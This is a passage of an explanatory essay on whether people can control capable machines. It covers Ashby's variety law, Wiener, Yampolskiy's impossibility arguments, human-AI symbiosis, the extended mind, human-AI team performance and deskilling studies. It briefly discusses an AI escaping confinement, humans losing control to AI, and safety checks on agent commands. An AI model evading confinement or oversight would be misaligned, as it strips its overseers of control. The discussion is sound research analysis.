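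If the lamp has a separate "off" button, pressing it turns the lamp off whatever state it was in, so nobody has to look first. The blind part of the formula then accounts for all of the control. The limit applies equally to people and machines, but how much it restricts a simple controller depends on which actions are available.

*Special Operations Forces* (Norman and Bar-Yam, 2016) argues that a controller needs enough variety at the scale where the problem occurs. If ten people on a rope each pull or rest independently, the group has 1,024 possible states but little combined force. If they all pull together, they can move a boat, but the group then has only two states, pulling and resting. Large effects require the parts to act together, which reduces the variety they would have had separately.

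Norman and Bar-Yam use the human body as an example. Muscles and nerves can catch a baseball, while the immune system, whose cells act largely on their own, can find and kill a single bacterium. Muscles could attack an infection only by destroying working tissue along with it. Similarly, cutting the power to a data centre to stop one faulty program would stop every other program running there. The same trade-off affects the people in charge. Each level of a hierarchy leaves out details as it passes reports up, and small decisions often depend on those details. A chief executive may therefore be in a good position to shut down a whole system but not to correct one of its actions.

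### Control that comes too late

In Ashby's basic game, the regulator has time to see the disturbance and respond before the outcome is settled. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people who control machines may not have that time. He granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they can build. But a machine might finish its task long before anyone understands how it did it, when criticism is no longer useful. Similarly, a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even if the brakes are perfect. Wiener concluded that understanding of machines should advance in step with their performance.

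IBM's programs for playing draughts (checkers) learned from records of earlier games by adjusting how much weight they gave to features of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat the person who had written it. Its tactics and even its weights could surprise the programmer, even though the programmer had chosen the features.

Control needs information as well as force. Wiener compared the lack of information to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which a patient may have healthy muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up because he gets no reliable sense of where his limbs are. The owner of a fast machine may likewise have a working off switch but not know until too late that he should have used it. This can happen even when the machine is not especially clever. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner with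 unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Similarly, most of the testers in Anthropic's Claude Code study could have refused the dangerous command but did not know that they should.

Counting bits per second puts Wiener's argument in Ashby's terms. The ship's telegraph and wheel carry about 6.3 bits a second. If gusts, traffic and shoals all came ten times as fast, they could require up to 63 bits a second, while the controls would still carry 6.3. At that rate, the crew could deal with only a tenth of what the ship met, even though the ship would be no more complex than before.

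Ashby (1958) described another problem of timing in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. Many controllers detect disturbances only through their own errors. A thermostat, for example, acts only after the room has become a little too cold. The better it holds the temperature, the smaller the errors and the less information it receives, so its control can never be perfect. This hardly matters in a living room, but if the first error could be irreversible, the controller needs some earlier warning, as when a mouse sees a cat and runs for its hole.

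Four months after Wiener's article, *Science* published a reply by Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program. In the excerpt in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argued that, except when it occasionally malfunctions, a machine puts out only what people have put in. Any intentions it seems to have, he said, are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

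Samuel may have been right about where a machine's behaviour comes from, but that doesn't answer Wiener's point about time. The bottle factory has no will either, and it does exactly what its owner specified. A trained AI model likewise comes entirely from its recipe, yet people can unknowingly put something into the recipe and find out too late. Samuel seems not to have changed his mind. Some twenty years later, commenting on another of Wiener's papers in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he wrote of Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation".

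### Is control of a more capable AI impossible?

Yampolskiy asks how people could remain safely in control while benefiting from an intelligence superior to their own, and he thinks complete control is impossible. He concentrates on the worst case, an AI that keeps improving itself until it far exceeds human ability, because a solution to that case would cover the easier ones. He accepts that people can fully control a program that plays noughts and crosses.

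He distinguishes four kinds of control by imagining a self-driving car whose passenger asks it to stop. Under explicit control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at a gym without being asked, because it calculates that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

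To show that explicit control must fail, Yampolskiy imagines giving the AI the order "Disobey!" Whether the AI obeys or disobeys, it has failed to follow an order. He argues that delegated control leaves the machine in charge. The two kinds of control between these give up some safety for control or some control for safety, and guarantee neither.

The paradox does show that no machine can carry out every order a person can phrase. The same is true of soldiers, and nobody concludes from this that armies are uncontrollable. The paradox doesn't apply to the order "stop", and designers can leave contradictory orders such as "disobey" out of the controls.

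Yampolskiy also relies on impossibility results from other fields, including those of Ashby, Conant, Touchette and Lloyd. Another is Rice's theorem in computer science, which implies that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave safely. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, has replied that people design the program themselves, so they can choose one whose behaviour they can check instead of having to judge an arbitrary one. Yampolskiy accepts this in theory but doubts that it will happen. He notes that a leading AI conference might draw 10,000 people and its safety workshop 100. Even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as the rest, he estimates, the chance that the first general AI would come from them is about 9%. Workshop attendance is weak evidence for his doubt, because it doesn't measure how carefully the other 9,900 people work.

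Yampolskiy's use of Ashby is more serious. He argues that an AI that is useful in the open world must be able to respond to an almost unlimited range of situations, and that people cannot restrict what it produces without removing the variety that makes it useful. The ferry example supports this, since a pilot who stays at the mooring is safe but makes no crossings. But this is a trade-off, and Yampolskiy accepts that people could give up some capability for some control, and that such a system could be very beneficial with only limited risk. He denies that partial control is good enough when the possible harm is human extinction. Ashby's arithmetic does not settle that question. Ashby compared his law to the conservation of energy, which ruled out perpetual motion and was then of great value to engineers.

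One reply to Yampolskiy is that people can restrict what the machine does. Even the largest model has little variety if it may answer only yes or no. A coding agent that works on a copy of a company's files, with no network connection, can damage only the copy. Yampolskiy regards such confinement as temporary at best, because a sufficiently capable system might find a way out. Low variety also doesn't guarantee low stakes, since a yes-or-no answer could decide whether a missile is launched.

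People can also make do with a simpler controller by settling for coarser goals. Ashby called lowering one's standards a somewhat trivial solution, though one worth remembering. If any landing within three metres of the jetty will do, three rudder settings are enough. A passenger who asks only to be home by ten can leave the route and the speed to the driver. But a coarse goal may leave out something its owner cares about. Wiener's factory owner, for example, specified "maximum output" but should also have mentioned sales.

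The remaining option is to make the controller larger by adding other people and machines. In an exercise by Ashby, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His ten signallers can bring him at most 576,000 bits a day in total, while the enemy's variety is ten million. He cannot direct the whole defence himself, but officers on the spot can see and decide most of it without him. An autopilot similarly handles gusts, so the crew needs only enough variety to choose the autopilot's targets. Ashby showed that if a regulator dealt perfectly with every disturbance, whoever set its target would have complete control of the outcome.

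This moves part of the problem elsewhere, since somebody has to control the helpers. Ashby concluded that Hitler's personal power to regulate Germany was "just 1 man-power", and that the rest had to come from other people. Using machines to oversee other machines raises the same difficulty. Yampolskiy expects that in any close combination of person and AI, the person will become a bottleneck as the AI improves and will eventually drop out. Whether this happens depends on what the person still adds, which researchers can test by comparing the pair's performance with that of the machine alone.

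## What is human–machine symbiosis, and does the pair do better than either alone?

Human–machine symbiosis is a close partnership in which a person and a machine each do the part of the work that suits them. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed it in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He doubted that the human partner would always be useful, a doubt Yampolskiy shared sixty years later.

Licklider found no study of how scientists and engineers spend their thinking hours, so in the spring and summer of 1957 he logged his own. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs, or telling an assistant how to plot them, and then saw the answer at once. When he wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, he found that no two had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours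 calculating comparable figures that he could then read in seconds. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that he chose problems largely by how much clerical work they involved.

One man's diary is weak evidence, and Licklider hoped he wasn't typical. But if his figure is right, a machine that did the clerical 85% would make the work at most about 6.7 times as fast (1/0.15), even if it did that part instantly, because the other 15% would take as long as before. Any further gain would require the machine to do some of the thinking.

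Licklider proposed that people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and make the final evaluation. They would also handle situations that are each too unlikely for anyone to have programmed for, but together too common to ignore. (Each of the ferry pilot's eleven rare currents occurs on only 1% of days, but together they account for 11%.) Computers would turn hypotheses into testable models, run simulations, plot graphs, look things up and calculate odds. They would also play a secondary role in diagnosis and pattern recognition.

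This required much quicker exchanges than the computers of 1960 allowed. Licklider imagined a commander who formulates his problem one day, spends the next day with a programmer, and receives twenty feet of printed numbers the following week, after the battle is over, from a calculation that took 47 seconds.

Licklider did not count every combination of person and machine as symbiosis. A machine that merely extends someone's arm or eye leaves all the initiative with that person. At the other extreme, people in some large automated systems of the 1950s did whatever work engineers had failed to automate, and he thought they were there "more to help than to be helped".

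Licklider expected machines to eventually outdo the brain at most of what it does. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. He figured this left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He thought those years would be the most creative in history.

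Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, had a different aim in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). A shorter version, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), defines it as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find a solution. Engelbart studied people together with their language, tools, methods and training. To show how much a tool matters, he tied a pencil to a brick, tried to write with it, and wondered how civilisation would have developed if all pencils were like that. In his account, the augmented person has no partner that might surpass her, but her ability depends on the whole combination and drops if she loses any part of it.

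Engineers also use "symbiosis" for machines physically coupled to the body. *Vocabulary at the Living–Machine Interface* traces this use to the idea of the cyborg, which appeared in the same year as Licklider's article and meant an organism that regulates itself partly through engineered additions. In a powered exoskeleton, for example, sensors track the wearer's joints, and motors add force. The wearer adjusts her stride in response, and the sensors then track the new stride. Tight coupling need not benefit the wearer, though. A prisoner wears an electronic ankle tag day and night for the court's benefit.

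### What biologists mean by symbiosis

Licklider took the word "symbiosis" from biology, and his example was a fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the wasp, and the wasp's larvae can feed only inside the fig. Biologists often use the word more broadly, for any lasting close association between unlike organisms. They call the relationship between the fig and the wasp mutualism, because both benefit. In commensalism, one benefits and the other is hardly affected, as when an orchid grows on a high branch to reach the light. In parasitism, one benefits at the other's expense, as a tapeworm does.

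Biologists also ask whether the partners can live apart. If they can, the association is facultative. In parts of Africa, a bird called the greater honeyguide leads people to wild bees' nests. The people break open the nests for honey and the bird eats the wax, but both could find other food. If a partner cannot live without the other, the association is obligate for that partner. It is obligate for both the fig and the wasp. With a tapeworm and its host, it is obligate only for the tapeworm, and the host would be better off without it.

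These terms fit machines awkwardly, because nobody has shown that a calculator or a chatbot has interests of its own. When people describe their relationship with an AI system as mutually beneficial, the other beneficiary is usually the company that sells the system. The Victorian novelist Samuel Butler pictured people as parasites on their machines.

Dependence is easier to establish. People probably need cooked food, for example. The primatologist Richard Wrangham argues that human teeth and guts are too small for a diet of raw wild food because the species adapted to cooked food, which is easier to chew and yields more energy. A German survey of people on long-term raw-food diets found that many were underweight and that a sizeable share of the younger women had irregular periods or none, even though they could buy their food in shops. Archaeologists disagree about when the dependence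 began. Wrangham puts it nearly two million years ago, but clear signs of regular fire use are much more recent.

People have kept control over cooking despite this dependence. Anyone can put out a cooking fire with a bucket of water, and doing so only delays dinner, because the neighbours have a fire too. A child can learn the technique, and no single supplier can withdraw it. In the notation used earlier, every system s that can feed a village includes some fire, but no particular fire appears in all of them. A tenant whose flat has only an electric hob has less control, because she depends on a grid she cannot repair. A company that can switch between several AI systems is closer to the village, provided those systems don't all fail together, while one that has built everything around a single system is closer to the tenant.

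### Could people and AI become one evolutionary individual?

In 2025 the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg asked whether humans and AI could become a single evolutionary individual. They compared this with the origin of complex cells, which arose when two kinds of microbe combined. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), people in such an individual might supply reproduction and energy while AI served as its information centre. Rainey and Hochberg see early signs of this in AI's influence on people's choice of partner and career, in the feedback between people and the systems they train, and in growing dependence on AI for memory and decisions.

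Dependence alone would not be enough for natural selection to act on human–AI pairs. As Rainey (2023) explained in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, offspring would have to inherit the interactions between people and AI that affect survival and reproduction. The pairs would have to differ in ways that affect how many new pairs each produces, and the new pairs would have to resemble the ones that produced them. This would not require any change to human DNA. It might be enough for society to give every child an AI system copied from its parents' AI systems.

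*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) compares this route with two others. In the first, AI systems might reproduce and evolve as a separate lineage, then form a lasting association with people, as the two microbes did. In the second, large AI systems might persist without reproducing and change the conditions under which people live and have children. This second route could affect human evolution but would not by itself create a new individual, because the human–AI pairs would not reproduce as pairs. Rainey thinks today's language models broadly fit the second route.

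Current practice is far from meeting the conditions. Companies give the same model to millions of people and replace it often, and children don't inherit their mother's assistant. A human generation also lasts decades, so selection among families would be much slower than product development. Businesses might meet the conditions sooner. Rainey suggests that if a firm's routines and knowledge were held in a portable AI system, someone could copy the system into a new firm, which would recruit its own staff and resemble the first. Competition could then favour the combinations of firm and AI that spread most reliably, and these firms would probably keep employees who complied with the system's routines.

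Hochberg says such a transition need not be threatening, since in many earlier ones the partners lost autonomy but formed more complex and stable organisations. But the loss was uneven. In complex cells, one microbe gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, while the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that people could end up in the mitochondrion's position, and that having created the AI would not protect them.

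All this is speculative, as Rainey acknowledges. But most complex cells would die without their mitochondria, and the mitochondria still don't run the cell. This is a good answer to the common argument that people will stay in charge because machines need them for electricity, repairs and money.

Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, points out that even if a human–AI composite became an evolutionary individual, able to reproduce as a unit, it would need further organisation to think as one. Philosophers have long debated the reverse possibility, that a person and a tool might think as a unit without reproducing together.

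### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that objects outside the head can be part of a person's mind. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes together. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees takes about a second in the imagination, but only about 0.3 seconds on the screen, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. Everyone would call this process thinking if it took place inside the head, so Clark and Chalmers also count it as thinking when it takes place on the screen.

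Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and goes there. In a parallel case, a woman called Inga, whose memory is normal, simply remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it. Otto's case has four features that support this:

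1. He consults the notebook whenever it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He automatically accepts what he reads.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, which is why it is there.

Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether the fourth feature is necessary.

Clark applied the idea to generative AI in 2025. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes him as arguing that AI systems can in principle be parts of a person's thinking, but that people need "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning critical habits that stop the outsourced thinking from damaging their own. This advice fits poorly with the third feature, automatic acceptance, because people who check a chatbot's answers are not accepting them automatically. If they did, they would believe its mistakes. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, conclude that people who use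 a language model well are consulting it rather than extending their minds in the original sense. The original conditions may also be out of date. White, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting boundaries, extended minds*, found that they fit poorly with smart homes and classrooms that learn about people in the background.

A more serious objection is that Otto's notebook, unlike an AI assistant, has no aims and no supplier. Otto wrote the entries himself, and nobody profits when he reads them. A company trains an AI assistant, can change it overnight and may earn more when people use it more. Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* compares Google to a private gas company that charges rent for heating, except that Google's product is part of how people think. Assistants can also act before their users do. *The Intercepted Self*, by Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, describes systems that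 anticipate what a person was about to do, for example by suggesting a reply to an email. A writer may accept a suggested ending to a sentence before deciding how she wanted to finish it. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) coins the word "midtention" for AI's part in forming such intentions, and discusses unequal power as one of the risks.

The best reply comes from Clark and Chalmers's 1998 paper, which suggested that other people could be part of someone's mind, such as a spouse, an accountant or the waiter at a favourite restaurant who remembers what a customer likes. All of these people have aims of their own, and the waiter has an employer. If they qualify, having aims and a supplier cannot rule out an AI assistant. Whether it qualifies depends on how far the person trusts it, relies on it and has access to it.

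The reply answers whether an assistant can be part of someone's mind, but it does not show that the person controls the assistant. A waiter may recommend the fish because the kitchen has too much of it, but the customer can taste it and go elsewhere next time. An accountant who cheats a client risks a lawsuit. Otto, however, would have trouble even noticing that someone had changed an address in his notebook. People with healthy memories have a similar weakness. In a 2019 University of Waterloo experiment described by New Scientist, volunteers typed out a list of words to help them remember it. They were later highly confident that a word planted by the researchers had been on the list all along. Clark himself worries that people who extend their thinking into online services become vulnerable to power cuts and cyberattacks.

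Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, make the bolder argument that AI is becoming part of the self. They conclude that outside constraints on AI are not enough, and that safety should come from people and AI regulating each other, with people keeping responsibility for goals and values. They present no experiment of their own, and they acknowledge that taking back independent judgement could become prohibitively difficult. If people could no longer refuse, the regulation would not be mutual. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) goes further and argues that disrupting a system someone is actively reasoning with can infringe their control over their own thinking, and so needs a proportionate justification. On this view, switching off a widely used assistant could take away some of its users' control over their thinking as well as a service.

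### Comparing the pair with each partner

A claim that people and AI do better together could mean that the pair beats the person alone, or that it beats the better of the two working alone. The first is much easier to achieve. A bad chess player using a good chess program will beat most people, but the program would also beat them without the player's help.

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and combinations of the two. On average the combinations did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two partners. They tended to outperform the stronger partner when that was the person and to fall short when it was the AI. Results were also worse when the task was to make a decision than when it was to create something. The results varied widely, and nearly 98% of the variation reflected real differences between experiments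 rather than chance. Margondai and colleagues point out that most of the experiments predate the leading language models and that many used simple classification systems.

Simple arithmetic shows why a stronger machine can make pairing less useful. Suppose a person and a machine each answer the same yes-or-no questions. When they agree, the pair gives that answer. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the person decides which. The pair's accuracy is then

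P(both right) + q × P(exactly one right)

where q is how often the person picks the right answer in a disagreement. Suppose the person alone is right 70% of the time and the two make mistakes independently.

| Machine alone | Only the person is right | Best possible pair | q needed to match the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 21% | 91% | 50% |
| 90% | 7% | 97% | 79% |
| 99% | 0.7% | 99.7% | 98% |

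With the weakest machine, the person can settle disagreements by tossing a coin without lowering accuracy. A person who picks the right answer in nine out of ten disagreements raises the 90% machine to 93.6% but lowers the 99% machine to 96.7%. Even perfect judgement would add only 0.7 percentage points to the best machine. Real mistakes are rarely independent, and if the person and the machine tend to fail on the same questions, the person can add even less.

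Newer studies have found similar problems outside simple classification. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, doctors diagnosing written cases scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors working without it. Perhaps the doctors who used GPT-4 gained so little because they did not know when to defer to it.

People can misjudge whether they work better with AI than without it. In 2025 the research organisation METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks on software they knew well and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. They took 19% longer with AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The early-2025 tools are long out of date, so the slowdown may not apply to current agents. The programmers' error about their own speed is a more lasting concern, because people decide whether to use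 a tool partly by how much it seems to help.

In Anthropic's test of Claude Code, an automated check blocked 89% of dangerous commands and human testers blocked 13.6%. If they made mistakes independently and either could block a command, together they would block about 90.5%, 1.5 percentage points more than the check alone. If people could overrule the check, the pair might do worse than the check alone.

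Pairing has the most to offer when the human and the machine are about equally good but make different mistakes. In 2025 OpenAI tested models on 1,320 professional tasks from 44 occupations. Margondai and colleagues report that graders rated the best model's work at least as good as the human expert's in just under half of the tasks. But this balance may not last, since on several kinds of well-defined task AI went from well below expert level to at least matching it within one or two years.

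### What happened in chess

Computers have long been better than humans at chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The following year, Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in which both could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier. The computers caught tactical mistakes for both players, which removed much of Kasparov's advantage.

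In 2005 an online chess tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. Strong players with computers beat the best computers playing alone. The winners were two American amateurs using three computers, who finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited the way the amateurs worked with their computers, and the result became a popular argument for human–machine teams.

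Chess programs kept improving, and an ordinary laptop can now beat the world champion. A person who overrules the program is usually making a mistake. People still use programs as partners in correspondence chess, which allows days for each move. Players choose which variations the program should examine at length, but at the highest level these choices rarely decide the result because nearly every game is a draw. People could clearly improve a top program's play for perhaps ten to twenty years, close to the fifteen Licklider guessed for thinking in general.

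Chess is unusually favourable to machines because the rules fix the goal and make the winner clear. In most work, somebody has to decide what is worth doing. Experiments that give everyone the same task cannot measure the value of that decision, and people could remain useful for making it even after they can no longer help with the task. Licklider expected people to set the goals, "at least in the early years".

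Margondai and colleagues recommend that people move towards specifying tasks, checking results and overseeing machines, though they find little sign of this shift in labour-market data so far. Checking results requires being able to tell who is right when person and machine disagree, which is the ability q stands for. People usually learn this by doing the work themselves, and they get less practice as the machine takes over.

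## What happens to human skill when a machine does the work?

Suppose a doctor who has worked with AI for several years misses a growth she should have found. She may have lost the ability to spot such growths, or she may never have learned. Or she may be as able as ever but look less carefully because the machine usually finds them. "Deskilling" properly covers only the loss of a skill and the failure to acquire it, but people often use the word for reduced effort too. The difference matters because a doctor who has lost the skill needs practice, one who never learned it needs teaching, and one who has stopped looking carefully needs a reason to start again.

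### Taking the tool away

Work done with a tool shows little about the user's skill, since a weak programmer and a strong one may hand in the same AI-written code. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls this blind spot the "stock–formation gap". Records of AI use cover many people but mostly show them using skills they already have. Controlled experiments can show whether people are forming new skills, but only on a small scale. The paper does not claim that AI is eroding learning across society, because neither kind of data could settle that.

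The obvious test is to take the tool away. To find out whether a skill has faded, researchers need to test the same people unaided before and after a period with the tool, along with similar people who never had it:

effect of the tool = change in users' unaided scores − change in non-users' unaided scores

If users' scores drop by ten points in a year and non-users' scores drop by four, the tool accounts for only six points of the users' drop. To find out whether a tool keeps people from learning a skill, researchers can randomly assign beginners to learn with or without it, then test everyone without it. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, so one test at the end is enough.

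Reduced effort is harder to detect, because someone who isn't trying does badly on either test. Researchers can record how often people give up, or pay them for correct answers. If scores recover with payment, people still had the skill.

### Experienced pilots and doctors

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying. All of them had learned thoroughly to fly by hand on instruments, but only two sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. (The flight director is a display that shows the pilot which way to move the controls.)

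The pilots had kept most of their hand-eye skills. When they flew an arrival without either aid, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot, and the difference could be due to chance. They did much worse at navigation, which a flight computer normally handles. Without it, only one pilot completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from an abandoned landing with no significant error. Six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing, and three descended below the published minimum altitude. Nearly all the pilots could still tune the radio beacons. Their worst errors came from failing to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

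Casner and colleagues also disabled the system that warns of faulty instruments and blocked the airspeed sensors, as ice had done on Air France Flight 447. Every pilot said something was wrong. But 15 of the 16 followed the false reading until a stall warning went off, and half of them set it off four times or more.

The experiment did not measure whether the pilots' skills had faded, because they had not taken the same test years earlier and there was no comparison group from less automated aircraft. Three of the 16 did not recall much early training in puzzling instrument readings, so they may never have learned to handle them. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment that provides better evidence of fading. Researchers trained pilots to proficiency, had them stop flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up well, but they became significantly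 worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising faults.

Airline pilots could keep their navigation skills sharp by following what the computer does as they fly, but some apparently don't. Casner and colleagues interrupted 16 pilots about every two minutes to ask what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered from the flight more often made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in errors. With so few pilots, the study only suggests that inattention weakens the skill, and pilots who navigate badly might also be more easily distracted.

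A study of Polish doctors seems more alarming. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked at 19 specialists who examine the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Each had done more than 2,000 examinations. In late 2021 their four centres began using an AI system on certain days to mark suspicious spots on the screen. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the change, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI in the three months after.

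The study has no group of doctors who never got the system, so it gives only the first half of the subtraction above. Other things changed too. In January 2022 Poland suspended its screening programme, the centres took more patients off their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The fall in detection remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex. But in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, still thought there were several reasons not to blame AI alone.

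The examinations done *with* AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before the system arrived. Yet in randomised trials AI raises detection by about eight percentage points. A change in the patients or the workload that lowered detection whether or not doctors used AI would explain both figures. Budzyń and colleagues think it more likely that doctors in those trials had grown used to AI and did worse than normal without it, which made AI look more effective than it is.

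Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors were probably making less effort rather than forgetting how to find adenomas. They had nearly 28 years' experience on average, had used the system for about three months, and still did almost half their examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues consider it unlikely that the skills of such experienced doctors would change much in so short a time. They suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when AI was helping. Another experiment found that people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

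Other evidence from the same field is more encouraging. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on Okumura and colleagues' study of AI-assisted colonoscopy, calls the results a "reassuring signal".

### People who are still learning

Researchers can run randomised experiments with beginners, and the results are clearer. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked software developers to write two features using Trio, a library of ready-made code they hadn't used before. There were 52 developers, mostly junior, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. One group had an AI assistant that would write all the code on request, and the other worked by hand. In a quiz straight afterwards, without AI, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The AI group had finished the coding about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.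 The quiz scores differed most on debugging, the ability to see that code is wrong and why.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| What they did with the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed the work over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix the errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
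| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then questioned it about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own methods, so perhaps the better engineers asked better questions. The quiz also came minutes after a 35-minute task that the researchers had encouraged everyone to do quickly. The study shows that people who were new to a library learned less about it in one sitting, on average, when an AI could do the work. It doesn't prove that AI makes people slower and dumber, a conclusion some readers drew and Goedecke questions in *How does AI impact skill formation?*

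A much larger trial, reported in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, had the same result among nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the pupils practised on problems, and then they sat an exam on similar problems with no help. Some classes practised with only their notes and textbook. Some also had GPT-4 as an ordinary chatbot. The rest had a tutor version of GPT-4, which was instructed to give hints and withhold answers, and was supplied with correct solutions and a list of common mistakes from their teachers.

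During practice, classes with the ordinary chat window scored 48% higher than classes with only books, and classes with the guided tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the chat-window classes scored 17% lower than the book-only classes, a difference of about five marks out of 100, since the average was only 32. The guided-tutor classes did about as well as the book-only classes, so their gain in practice did not carry over to the exam.

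The pupils' most common message to GPT-4 was "What is the answer?" When Bastani and colleagues repeatedly asked it this question, it was right only 51% of the time. These errors don't seem to explain the exam results, because pupils did not do clearly worse on exam questions matching the problems GPT-4 got wrong most often. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the pupils relied on GPT-4 and did too little of the thinking themselves. If so, a more accurate model would not have helped them learn.

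A later set of experiments supports this. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave adults a newer model, GPT-5, which they had supplied with the correct solutions. In the second and largest of their three experiments, 585 people worked through fraction problems. Some had the AI in a sidebar until the researchers removed it without warning before the last three problems. This group solved 71% of those three, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 77%. In a smaller experiment on reading, the figures were 76% and 89%.

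People don't forget how to do fractions in 15 minutes. The AI users had missed some practice, but they may also have been trying less hard, especially as their pay didn't depend on getting answers right. In the reading experiment they skipped 8% of the final questions, compared with 1% in the other group, but the difference was smaller in the large fractions experiment and could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder than it used to.

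Most of the damage was among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people who had worked alone. The two groups of AI users had done about equally well on a test at the start, though they may have differed in how much they cared. Everyone took the final test immediately, so the experiments cannot show whether the effect lasts until the next day or builds up over years.

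The best-known study in this area may be *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), in which a team at MIT recorded the brain activity of people writing essays with and without the chatbot. Liu and colleagues list it among studies with small samples. Lower brain activity during an assisted task also doesn't necessarily mean that a person has lost any ability.

### When people keep what they learn

NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* describes customer-service workers who received suggested replies from an AI system trained on successful conversations. When the system broke down, as it sometimes did without warning, workers who had been using it still did better than workers who had never had it, so they had apparently learned from the suggestions. Brynjolfsson's *Generative AI at Work* reports that beginners and weaker workers gained in both speed and quality. The most experienced workers got slightly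 faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

AI tutors have also done well in several trials. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, pupils in half the classes spent about half their lessons working in pairs with Gemini, in a mode that guides them towards an answer. Their scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other classes, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. The true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly twice that. Pupils who were already strong gained more. Google was evaluating its own product, but an outside firm wrote and ran the tests.

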